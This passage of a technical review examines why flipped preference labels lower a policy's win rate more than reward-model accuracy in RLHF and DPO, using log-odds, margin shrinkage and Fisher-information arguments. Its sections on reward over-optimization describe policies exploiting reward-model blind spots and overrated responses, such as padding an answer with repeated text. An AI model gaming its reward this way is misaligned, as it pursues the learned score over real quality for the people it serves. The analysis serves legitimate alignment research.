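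### Percentage points and the choice of opponent

Because a percentage point of accuracy may not represent the same amount of damage as a point of win rate, the two can also be compared in log-odds. The conversion hardly changes the results of the two main DPO studies, whose accuracies and win rates lie mostly between 35% and 67%, where a point of either equals roughly 0.04 in log-odds. The gap that Luo and colleagues found at 30% flips remains. At 40% flips, the policies of Wu and colleagues lost 0.35 in log-odds of accuracy and 0.21 in log-odds of win rate, so the loss was still not amplified in win rate.

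The choice between percentage points and log-odds matters more when win rates start high. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's win rate from 84.5% to 79.6% on HH-RLHF and from 60.3% to 55.5% on UltraFeedback. Both drops are about 5 percentage points, but in log-odds they are 0.33 and 0.20.

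A weak opponent can therefore make the same damage look mild. Suppose that flips always cost 0.64 in log-odds, the loss that Luo and colleagues measured at 30% flips. The loss in percentage points would then depend on how often the clean-label policy beats the chosen opponent:

| Clean-label policy's win rate | Win rate after flips | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 34.5% | 15.5 |
| 75% | 61.2% | 13.8 |
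| 90% | 82.6% | 7.4 |
| 95% | 90.9% | 4.1 |

Real policies only roughly follow this pattern. With 20% of labels flipped, policies trained with Luo and colleagues' method won 53.7% of the time, on average, against DPO trained for two passes on clean labels. Two-pass DPO beats one-pass DPO 62.2% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model predicts that Luo and colleagues' method would beat one-pass DPO about 66% of the time. In a single training run, it won 72.7% of the time.

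### How much of the gap remains

The corrections for scale and test labels can be combined. The last column below assumes that a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random and that the judge makes no errors, which favours the view that the gap is an artefact. The Zhang rows refer to *Two Minds Better Than One*.

| Policies | Flip rate | Ratio in points | Ratio in log-odds | Ratio in log-odds, 25% of test labels wrong |
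|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, DPO, two passes | 10% | 3.4 | 3.1 | 1.0 |
| Same | 20% | 4.4 | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Same | 30% | 11 | 10 | 3.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DPO, Helpful | 20% | 1.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, DPO, Harmless | 20% | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, PPO, Helpful | 30% | 3 to 16 | 3 to 15 | 1.1 to 4.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, DPO | 40% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

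The results of Wu and colleagues and the DPO results of Zhang and colleagues fit this view easily because they show little or no amplification. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), which follows the protocol of Wu and colleagues, reports a smaller accuracy loss for DPO at 40% flips, 6.3 points instead of 8.4. With that loss, the ratio in points would be about 0.85, still below 1. Its experiment may not be an independent replication, because many other accuracies in the two papers match to the first decimal place.

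Under these assumptions, the gap that Luo and colleagues found at 10% flips disappears, as does most of the gap at 20%. But the assumptions are generous. If only 6% of test labels are wrong, the three log-odds ratios are 2.6, 3.4 and 8.7. If the judge is also wrong on a quarter of prompts, the ratios are 2.0, 2.7 and 7.6. At 30% flips, win rate falls by several times as much as accuracy in each of these cases. The corrections also don't account for the PPO result, unless the reward model lost about as much accuracy at 30% flips as at 40%.

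The one-pass policies of Luo and colleagues are the hardest to explain this way, because their accuracy rose with the flip rate while their win rate fell. Random errors in the test labels can shrink a change in accuracy, but neither they nor a change of scale can turn a drop into a rise.

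## The view that optimization compounds the reward model's errors

If flipped labels harm the reward model mostly on the responses that a policy learns to write during training, win rate could fall while accuracy on held-out comparisons holds steady. Pan and colleagues take this view, arguing that a reward model memorizes the errors in its labels and that policy optimization "does not suppress but rather amplifies these errors" because the policy exploits the reward model's blind spots. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that dividing a response's single, noisy score too finely among its words can amplify the score's uncertainty and destabilize training.

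### How errors could compound

The argument has four steps:

1. Noisy labels leave scattered errors in the learned reward, so some responses score too high and others too low.
2. Optimization favours high scores, which can come from real quality or from a lucky error. The responses it selects are therefore overrated on average, even if the errors average zero over all responses.
3. The policy shifts towards these responses and away from the text in the labelled comparisons. The reward model has little to go on there, so its errors are larger.
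4. Larger errors give further optimization more to exploit, and the policy moves further still.

Response length is a typical example. If longer answers are usually better in the labelled data, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then keeps adding text even when more text no longer helps. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a PPO policy, asked for the airport closest to Seattle, named the right one and then repeated many times that it is a major hub.

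Any imperfect reward leads to some selection of overrated responses. The errors compound only if they also grow as the policy moves.

### Selection with well-behaved errors

A simple model shows how much damage selection can do by itself. Suppose that the true and learned rewards of the reference policy's responses are jointly Gaussian with correlation ρ, and that both have a standard deviation of 1. The learned reward then orders two random responses correctly with probability

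accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Best-of-N raises the average true reward by ρ times the expected maximum of N standard normal draws. This maximum is 1.77 for N = 16 and 3.24 for N = 1,000. The table shows the effect of noisy labels lowering ρ from 0.9 to 0.8. The win rates are against a policy that uses the reward with ρ = 0.9 and the same N, and the judge always prefers the response with the higher true reward.

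| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.8 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward accuracy | 85.6% | 79.5% | 6.1 points |
| Gain from best-of-16 (standard deviations) | 1.59 | 1.41 | 0.18 |
| Win rate with best-of-16 | 50% | 43% | 7 points |
| Gain from best-of-1,000 (standard deviations) | 2.92 | 2.59 | 0.32 |
| Win rate with best-of-1,000 | 50% | 35% | 15 points |

With best-of-16, win rate falls about 1.2 times as much as accuracy, so selection hardly amplifies the errors. With best-of-1,000, it falls about 2.4 times as much. Hard selection can therefore amplify even well-behaved errors, but only moderately.

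This model can't easily reproduce the results of Luo and colleagues at 30% flips. Their accuracies of 66.7% and 65.3% correspond to correlations of about 0.50 and 0.46. Both policies would need responses about 13 standard deviations above the average learned reward for such a small difference to lower win rate to 34.5%. They would still need about 7 standard deviations if a quarter of the test labels are wrong at random, which is more than the best of a billion samples would reach.

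Gaussian errors also never make further optimization harmful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* considers a learned reward that equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise. Each extra unit of learned reward then still adds ρ² units of true reward on average, which is 0.81 for ρ = 0.9 and 0.64 for ρ = 0.8. True reward can fall only if the errors have a different distribution or change as the policy moves.

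### Rare but very large errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when a few of the reward model's errors are extremely large. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows, that is, if e^(tx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0. When the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies earn an arbitrarily high learned reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy and performing no better than it.

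A policy can raise its average reward with little KL divergence by putting a small probability on responses with enormous errors. Suppose that a response's error exceeds x with probability 1/x². If the policy puts 1% of its probability on responses with errors above 1,000, its average reward rises by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. Putting 0.1% on errors above 10,000 raises the average just as much, with a KL divergence of about 0.01. If the errors were Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 10 would require a KL divergence of 50.

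Kwa and colleagues prove the opposite for light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality. The optimal policy's true quality then grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks, provided true quality has no upper bound.

Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two public reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with both models, and 16,000 texts from a chat model with the larger one. Most of the reward distributions looked roughly normal, but the larger model's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched directly for inputs that the larger model overrated. The best one scored only about 2 above a typical response and was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13. These reward models therefore seem safe from the worst case, although the researchers caution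 that real errors are probably not independent of quality.

Errors can do harm even without heavy tails. Suppose the reference policy produces a certain bad response once in 10,000 attempts, and the reward model scores it 1 higher than everything else. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the response's odds by about 22,000 and produces it 69% of the time. Only about 1 in 5,000 random comparisons includes this response, so the error lowers the reward model's accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. With β = 0.5, the optimal policy would produce it only 0.07% of the time.

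Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low average error in the reward model guarantees low regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best achievable true reward. But they also prove that for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain with commonly used KL penalties.

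The theorem shows that, in the worst case, a small accuracy loss can accompany a large loss in quality. It doesn't establish how often random flips cause such a loss, but there is some reason to expect large errors from them. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a paper on robot learning, notes that random flips corrupt easy comparisons as well as hard ones and so add labels "that no reward function can explain". *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) warns that confident errors in the reward could badly misguide a policy. But Kwa and colleagues didn't compare reward models trained on clean and flipped labels, so their tests can't show whether flips make the tails heavier.

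### Errors that grow as the policy moves

The evidence that errors grow away from the training data is better. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a gold reward model with 6 billion parameters labelled 100,000 comparisons without errors, and reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from them. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, and let a and b be constants that depend on the reward model. The average gold reward, measured from the reference policy's level, followed these curves:

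- best-of-N: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using results with up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. Gold reward rises, peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-N, and then falls. They attribute b mostly to responses outside the reward model's training distribution.

On these curves, a small initial difference between two reward models could grow into a large one. As an invented example, suppose a is 1 for both models, and b is 0.20 with clean labels and 0.25 with flipped ones. At d = 1, which is roughly best-of-6, the gold rewards are 0.80 and 0.75. At d = 3, roughly best-of-22,000, they are 1.20 and 0.75. The gap grows with the square of the distance, from 0.05 to 0.45.

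The experiment suggests that flipping labels might raise b, but it doesn't show this because it had no flipped labels. Reward models trained on more comparisons reached higher gold rewards and over-optimized less, and flipping labels has much the same effect as removing data. By the estimate in the previous section, 90,000 comparisons with 25% noise carry about as much information as 22,500 clean ones.

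Evidence is mixed on whether a reward model's loss on held-out validation data predicts how well it withstands optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss withstand it equally well, regardless of their size and amount of training data. But when Coste and colleagues compared five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, the one with the highest validation loss did not lead to over-optimization, while others with lower losses did.

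Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, directly tested whether a reward model is less accurate on new responses. They collected the responses that PPO policies wrote during training and classed a response as unfamiliar if it contained any token that was very unlikely given the reward model's training data. They then paired each response with one from the initial policy and checked whether the reward model and a gold reward model preferred the same one. In three runs, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 72 to 76% of pairs with familiar responses, which was close to its test-set accuracy, but on only 58 to 62% of pairs with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar responses became more common as training went on.

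This is good evidence for the view's central claim that held-out accuracy can miss errors on the responses the policy comes to write. In another experiment, they trained a reward model with 82.9% test accuracy on UltraFeedback, used it for PPO, and had GPT-4o compare the policy with its starting model. The policy's win rate fell from 50.8% after 79 steps to 46.8% after 158, although the learned reward kept rising. Again, the experimenters flipped no labels, so the growth in errors is a general problem of optimization. It can explain why modest label noise causes large losses only if flipped labels make the growth worse.

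### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Coste and colleagues tested this in 2023 with models that are small by current standards. A 7-billion-parameter reward model, treated as the gold standard, labeled 46,000 comparisons, and they flipped either none or 25% of the labels. They optimized a 1.4-billion-parameter policy against much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters. With best-of-N, they found over-optimization difficult to observe without flipped labels, even with 12,500 samples, but obvious when 25% were flipped.

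They also compared single reward models with ensembles of five, which can limit the effect of an error that only one member makes. Ensembles raised the final best-of-N gold reward over the average single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and by up to about 75% with flipped labels. This suggests that a single reward model trained on flipped labels has more errors for selection to exploit.

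The disagreement between the five reward models gives a rough idea of how these errors develop. When PPO optimized their average score, disagreement grew almost threefold during training with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with flipped ones, but it was already much higher at the start with flips. Noise seems to have given optimization larger errors to begin with, and moving the policy multiplied them by a similar factor in both cases. (Disagreement misses any error that all five share, so this is only a partial measure.)

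Dai and colleagues flipped 15% of the labels for a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters. The final gold reward fell for every training method they tried, including the one they designed to keep the policy near familiar responses. They show this only as training curves and don't compare it with the loss in reward accuracy.

Neither experiment therefore shows whether the policy lost more than the reward model did. Coste and colleagues give only a range of 60 to 75% for the accuracy of their reward models. Pan and colleagues, who state the view most directly, also trained policies against reward models with flipped labels. Their method for handling noise cut the reward model's squared error by 11 to 36%, depending on the dataset, and raised the policies' safety scores by 1 to 5 points over ordinary training. But they trained no policy with clean labels, so their results show that a better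 reward model helps but don't show that optimization amplifies its errors. The best evidence of amplification with PPO is still the 25.6-point fall in win rate in the simulation by Zhang and colleagues.

### Control tasks

In robotics, Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *RIME* that corrupting only 10% of preference labels can dramatically degrade performance. They cite *B-Pref*, in which Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) trained simulated walking robots and robot arms from comparisons between short clips of behaviour. One simulated teacher always preferred the clip with the higher true reward, and another flipped 10% of those labels. Both algorithms they tested learned fairly well from the first teacher but often did poorly with the second.

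These experiments train the policy and reward model in a loop. The policy acts, the teacher compares clips of its behaviour, the reward model learns from the new labels, and the policy trains on the updated reward. Cheng and colleagues describe one way an error can spread through this loop. In a common algorithm, the policy first explores without labels and then switches to the learned reward. If the labels are noisy, the biased reward distorts the network that estimates future rewards, and training on those estimates makes the policy lose what it had learned. With 30% of labels flipped, performance dropped sharply at the switch.

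Language models are probably less fragile, because they start from a competent reference policy and a KL penalty usually keeps them near it. A walking robot also collects a reward at every time step, so small errors can add up over an episode. Lee and colleagues measured success as a share of the return from training on the true reward, which is hard to compare with a win rate. The 10% result is a reason to take small flip rates seriously, but it doesn't show how much amplification to expect in a language model.

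### Can DPO compound errors?

Ordinary DPO trains only on a fixed set of comparisons, so the policy can't keep finding overrated new responses and moving towards them. Dai and colleagues therefore regard over-optimization in DPO as a different problem, overfitting to the training data. In their experiments, a DPO policy beat one trained with plain PPO on 62% of prompts, a result they attribute to PPO's over-optimization.

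DPO can nevertheless over-optimize. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR summaries, using seven values of β. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As policies moved further from the reference, win rate first rose and then fell, roughly following the curve described above for reinforcement learning. With weak KL constraints, the policies did best about a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data and then got worse.

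They attribute this to the DPO loss leaving much of the policy undetermined. The loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two responses in a comparison change relative to each other. If training cuts both probabilities to a tenth, the loss is the same as before, but nine-tenths of their probability has moved to responses that may not appear in any comparison. Flipped labels could affect where that probability goes, though the experiment included none.

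Even without flipped labels, the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward had no discernible relationship with win rate among models of the same size. So label noise may not be why the two measures were only weakly related in the experiment by Luo and colleagues.

DPO's lack of a feedback loop could explain why Zhang and colleagues found a large loss with PPO and at most 2.5 points with DPO, though they also used different flip rates. It doesn't explain the 15.5-point loss that Luo and colleagues found with DPO. If that loss came from over-optimization, a second pass over the data should have hurt the policies trained on flipped labels, or at least helped them much less. Instead, it raised win rate by 12.2 points with clean labels, 12.3 with 10% flips, 11.6 with 20% and 8.1 with 30%. The smaller gain at 30% may reflect compounding, but the loss was already 11.4 points after the first pass.

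## The view that noise shrinks reward margins and blurs close comparisons

Flipped labels can lower win rate even if the reward model still orders every pair of responses correctly. When labels contradict each other, training produces smaller differences between rewards, which push the policy less strongly away from the reference. Reward accuracy doesn't measure the size of these differences, so it need not change. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) attribute the stability of accuracy to noise making a reward model less certain of its predictions without reversing them.

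When data is limited, noisy labels also make it harder to learn which of two similar responses is better. A policy may depend on these fine distinctions more than an accuracy test does.

### How flips shrink margins

Suppose that annotators prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that an experimenter then flips each label with probability ε. By the same reasoning as for the total noise rate, the share of labels that favour A becomes

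p′ = ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

Okabe, Kishida and colleagues (2026) use this formula in *Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* to estimate that about 5% of the labels in researchers' comparisons of crystals are flipped. Such an estimate requires assuming that fewer than half of the labels are flipped, because flipping 70% of labels produces the same data as flipping 30% of the labels of people with the opposite preferences.

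Subtracting one half from both sides gives

p′ − 1/2 = (1 − 2ε)(p − 1/2).

Flips bring every preference closer to even odds, but p′ stays on the same side of one half as p as long as ε is below one half. With unlimited data, a model could therefore still learn the correct order of every pair. Luo and colleagues use a more general version of this formula in which each label has its own reliability, and it reduces to this one when all labels are equally reliable.

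The margins do shrink. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the margin m is the log-odds of the preference, so the margin after flips is m′ = ln(p′ / (1 − p′)), with p = σ(m):

| True margin | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 1.22 | 0.76 | 0.37 |
| Upper limit | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 | 0.41 |

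Noise multiplies small margins by almost exactly 1 − 2ε. It shrinks large margins more, because no margin can exceed ln((1 − ε)/ε). This limit exists because a share ε of the labels would favour B even if every annotator preferred A.

Label flips shrink large margins more than small ones, so they can occasionally change the order of two rewards even with unlimited data. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have true rewards of 3, 2.8, 0 and 1.4. If the data compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C, a reward model trained with 10% of the labels flipped puts A 1.83 above C and B 2.11 above C, so it ranks B above A. This can't happen when the data compare every pair of responses equally often.

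Noise also makes margins grow more slowly during training. DPO starts with every implicit margin at zero, so all comparisons initially have equal weight, and the flipped ones push the policy in the wrong direction. If a fraction ε of labels is flipped, the average push in the right direction is 1 − 2ε times what it would be with clean labels. With 30% of labels flipped, the first steps move the policy only 40% as far in the right direction. Noise can therefore shrink margins in short training runs as well as long ones.

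### From smaller margins to a lower win rate

If flips multiply every reward by c, the usual training objective becomes

c · E[r] − β · KL = c · (E[r] − (β/c) · KL).

The factor outside the brackets doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect as raising the KL penalty from β to β/c. With 30% of labels flipped, c is about 0.4, which is equivalent to making β 2.5 times as high. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy with this noise multiplies the odds of a response with a true advantage of 1 by about 55, compared with about 22,000 for clean labels.

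To see what this does to win rate, suppose that the true rewards of the reference policy's responses to a prompt follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and that the judge always prefers the response with the higher true reward. Reweighting this distribution by exp(c · r/β) raises its mean by c · s²/β and leaves its spread unchanged. The trained policy then beats the reference with probability

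win rate = Φ(c · s / (β√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The table takes a clean-label policy that beats the reference 80% of the time and applies c = 1 − 2ε to every margin:

| Flip rate | Win rate against the reference | Win rate against the clean-label policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 75% | 43% |
| 20% | 69% | 37% |
| 30% | 63% | 31% |
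| 40% | 57% | 25% |

Every ranking is still correct in this example, so accuracy doesn't fall. The policy loses only because it moves less towards the better responses.

The last column is comparable with the 45.9%, 41.7% and 34.5% that Luo and colleagues measured at the first three flip rates. If the clean-label policy beat the reference only 70% of the time, the example would give 46%, 42% and 38%. Shrinkage could explain most or all of their loss. It could also explain why win rate fell while accuracy rose in their one-pass runs, which the other two views don't easily explain. But the match is weak evidence, because the 70% and 80% are assumptions and many other kinds of damage would also grow steadily with the flip rate.

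Shrinking the margins can erase the gain from preference training, but it can't make a policy worse than the reference as long as the policy still moves in the right direction. This could explain why the DPO policies of Wu, Xie and colleagues lost only 5.4 points of win rate at 40% flips. In the example, 40% flips remove about three-quarters of the gain over the reference, so a loss of 5.4 points would fit a gain of only about 7 points from preference training. But the policies' accuracy fell even further, which shrinkage alone doesn't explain.

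This view also doesn't explain the steeper decline that Gao and colleagues found near 50% noise. In the example, each additional 10% of flipped labels lowers the win rate by 5 to 7 points throughout the range from 0% to 50%.

### Why close pairs suffer first

Fisher information measures how much information a label provides about a margin. It depends on how strongly the label's probability responds to a change in the margin, and flipping labels at rate ε multiplies that response by 1 − 2ε. For a close pair, this reduces the information to (1 − 2ε)² of its clean level, so noisy labels require many more comparisons. Flip rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% leave 64%, 36%, 16% and 4% of the information, respectively.

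Labels on lopsided pairs lose information too, but ordering such a pair correctly requires much less of it. Suppose that a model has the equivalent of 101 independent labels on each pair and follows the majority. (Most datasets have one label per comparison, but a reward model also learns from similar comparisons.) The chance that it orders the pair correctly is roughly:

| True margin | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
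|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 66% | 62% | 58% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 99% | 98% | 93% | 84% | 69% |
| 3 | >99% | >99% | >99% | >99% | 97% |

For the pair with a margin of 0.5, raising the flip rate from 0% to 10% removes less than 2 points, while raising it from 30% to 40% removes 15. Going from 40% to 50% removes the remaining 19. If the policy's gains depend on many distinctions of this size, its win rate would fall slowly at first and then quickly, as Gao and colleagues found.

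Such distinctions probably matter more for training a policy than for an accuracy test. Test sets contain many easy pairs, often with responses from different models, while a policy in training has to choose among its own responses, which are often similar. Razin and colleagues found that a reward model trained on UltraFeedback comparisons ordered 76.2% of UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.7% of pairs written by the policy it was going to train. Part of this gap may come from unfamiliar text, but a reward model trained entirely on that policy's responses still ordered only 66.0% of such pairs correctly, which suggests that they are also harder to order.

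A mistake on a close pair lowers quality only slightly, by definition. But a narrow win adds as much to win rate as a large one, so many small mistakes could lower win rate a lot when the opponent is about equally good, as a policy trained on clean labels usually is. The judge's own errors limit this effect, since a judge that can't tell two responses apart will choose between them almost at random.

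Flips on close pairs are also the hardest to find, because a single label against the better response looks much like ordinary disagreement. Luo and colleagues prove that, if a label is as likely to be flipped as not, even someone who knew the true margin m would have a 1/(1 + e^|m|) chance of misjudging whether it was flipped. That chance is 38% for a margin of 0.5 and 5% for a margin of 3.

### How much data offsets the noise

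Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study DPO and related methods in a simplified setting. Each prompt belongs to one of two clusters, and the cluster determines which of two responses is correct. If the clusters are far enough apart, the error rate on new prompts stays close to zero as long as

ε ≤ 1/2 − C · ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log N / N),

where N is the number of comparisons, γ measures how concentrated each cluster is, and C is a constant. With more data, accuracy withstands flip rates closer to 50%. Going from 200 to 20,000 comparisons brings the threshold about seven times closer. For less concentrated clusters, the data required grow at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2ε)²), ignoring logarithmic factors. Near 50%, the error rate rises to one half in roughly a straight line.

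They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements that an AI with a given trait would or wouldn't make. For "willingness to make acausal trades", the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were far apart, and accuracy stayed high even when many labels were flipped. The representations were closer together for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy began to decline steadily at a lower flip rate. An instruction-tuned version of the model separated the statements better and tolerated more noise, while a 3-billion-parameter model separated them less well and tolerated less. Differences in separation could help explain why accuracy losses vary so much between studies.

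The separation in this theory is between kinds of prompts, so it supports the argument about close pairs of responses only by analogy. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they show how accuracy can stay high under heavy noise but not how win rate changes.

### Margins and confidence in trained reward models

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports the most direct measurements of shrinkage. Wu trained reward models based on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2 billion) on about 161,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, and swapped 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels at random. Swapping 10% of the labels reduced accuracy on held-out comparisons by only 0.9 points, but the average margin shrank much faster. According to a curve fitted to the results, the margin halved when 16% of the labels were swapped for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma-2.

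If every margin shrank to exactly 1 − 2ε of its original size, the average would halve with 25% of labels swapped. DeBERTa's earlier halving is consistent with the extra shrinkage of large margins. Gemma's halving is harder to explain, because with 33% of labels swapped, no margin should keep more than about 35% of its size. Its rewards may have been too confident for such noisy labels, or training with clean labels may have stopped before the margins reached their full size. The formula correctly predicts that margins shrink, but it doesn't predict the amount well.

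Wu also found that flipped labels changed how the reward model ordered pairs, as well as shrinking margins. With 10% of labels flipped, the model already ordered 11.3% of test pairs differently from the one trained on clean labels. If accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, about 6.1% of pairs must have gone from right to wrong and 5.2% from wrong to right. We would expect changes in both directions if close pairs had become hard to order, although two models trained on clean labels with different random seeds would presumably disagree on some pairs too.

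The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly with high confidence fell from 39% with clean labels to almost zero at 50% swaps, but the share it ordered wrongly with high confidence did not increase. This counts against the idea that random flips create rare but very large errors for the policy to exploit, at least on text like the training data. However, the correlation between a response's reward and its length rose from 0.16 to 0.29 at 30% swaps. Superficial features such as length can account for more of the reward as the useful signal shrinks.

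Shen and colleagues found a similar loss of confidence on four datasets, using models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. As they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the preferred response would win moved towards 50%. It moved faster on HH-RLHF and on LMSYS, a set of human votes on chatbot responses, than on the other two datasets. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels also roughly halved the calibration error (the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies), from 0.183 to 0.086. The reward model trained on unflipped labels had been overconfident, so some of the confidence lost through flipping was unjustified.

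They describe accuracy as unaffected until 30 to 40% of labels are flipped, which overstates how well the models tolerate noise. At 30% flips, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their peak accuracy. But random guessing is right half the time, so a model that falls from 65% accuracy to chance still keeps 77% of its peak. The lowest figure, 79% for Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF, could mean that the model had lost almost everything it had learned. The results on UltraFeedback, where the models kept 93 to 95%, fit the claim much better.

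In other experiments, accuracy clearly fell. Xu and colleagues report in *When Human Preferences Flip* that the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward dropped sharply as they flipped more labels. The probability of a flip there depended on features of the comparison, such as length. When flips are uneven, the probability can exceed one half for some comparisons even if the average is low, and the model then learns the wrong order for those comparisons. Accuracy also fell steeply in the Golden HH experiment by Kong and colleagues. Stable accuracy is common but not guaranteed at moderate flip rates.

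### Which comparisons lose accuracy

If noise blurs fine distinctions first, accuracy should fall more on hard comparisons than on easy ones. *Beyond Binary Preferences* tests this by replacing some of the ratings in the HelpSteer2 dataset with random ones and training Llama-3.1-8B as a reward model. The ratings have seven levels, from "significantly worse" to "significantly better". Replacing half of them reverses only about 21% of the preferences, because a random rating is as likely to favour one response as the other and is sometimes a tie.

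| Test | Original ratings | Half replaced | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, Chat | 94.1% | 89.4% | −4.7 |
| RewardBench, Chat Hard | 72.8% | 63.6% | −9.2 |
| RewardBench, Safety | 89.7% | 87.8% | −1.9 |
| RewardBench, Reasoning | 80.4% | 61.9% | −18.5 |
| RM-Bench, Easy | 86.2% | 88.6% | +2.4 |
| RM-Bench, Hard | 41.8% | 34.6% | −7.2 |

The difficult chat comparisons lost about five times as many points as the safety ones, as the view predicts. An average over the whole benchmark would hide much of this difference. But the trends are irregular, and with three-quarters of the ratings replaced, accuracy went back up to 72.4% on Reasoning and 40.5% on RM-Bench Hard. Differences of several points between single training runs may mean little.

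Greater reliance on style could also explain the RM-Bench results. In the benchmark's hard comparisons, the worse response has the more elaborate style, and in its easy ones the better response does. A reward model that relied more on style would do worse on the hard comparisons and better on the easy ones, which is what happened. This pattern fits Wu's finding about length at least as well as it fits a loss of fine distinctions.

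The experimenters also moved ratings up or down by one level, which can turn a weak preference into a tie but can't reverse it. Even when they did this to every rating, average accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for the original ratings. Errors in the strength of a preference did little harm to accuracy as long as its direction survived. (They did not train policies on any of these reward models.)

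### Whether margins matter when accuracy doesn't change

So far, the evidence concerns what flips do to rewards. The view also requires that smaller margins make the policy worse. Razin and colleagues prove that they slow it down. They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards that a policy's responses to the same prompt receive. The time that gradient-based training needs to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

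(average reward variance)^(−1/3).

If label flips multiply all rewards by 0.4, the reward variance falls to 16% of its value and this minimum time rises by a factor of about 1.8. A policy can therefore improve arbitrarily slowly with a perfectly accurate reward model, yet improve quickly with a much less accurate one.

The same thing happened in the paper's experiments, which trained a policy with 2.8 billion parameters against several reward models and used a public reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. One of the models used for training was ArmoRM with its rewards divided by 1,000 on half of the prompts. It ordered every pair correctly, but training against it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training against models with accuracies of only 59 to 66% on the policy's responses. After one epoch, the gain in gold reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with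 accuracy on UltraFeedback pairs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These correlations come from only a few reward models and vary between experiments. With a smaller policy, the correlation for variance alone was 0.41, and in another variation it was 0.26. Dividing rewards by 1,000 also shrinks reward margins far more than label flips do at ordinary rates. In longer runs, low accuracy still made the gold reward level off sooner and sometimes fall.

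In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with several versions of the DPO loss and compared each policy with plain DPO, using a reward model as judge. One version encourages larger margins by replacing log σ(m) with log σ(m − 1). It had the same accuracy as plain DPO, 71.2%, but won 54.9% of the comparisons against it. With only 5,000 training comparisons, it won 53.1% even though its accuracy was 1.4 points lower. These results are consistent with the view that flips lower win rate by shrinking margins, since encouraging larger margins had the opposite effect. On AlpacaEval 2.0, however, this version did no better than plain DPO.

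Results from their main method are evidence that fine distinctions are not important. The method uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger, and requires the stronger one to have the larger margin. In one variant, every preference appeared equally often as the stronger one, so training included many close pairs. In the other, the researchers paired preferences at random, so lopsided pairs appeared more often. The first variant reached 80.0% accuracy by getting more close pairs right, though it got fewer lopsided ones right. The second reached only 71.1% accuracy but had the higher win rate against plain DPO, 62.4% compared with 57.8%.

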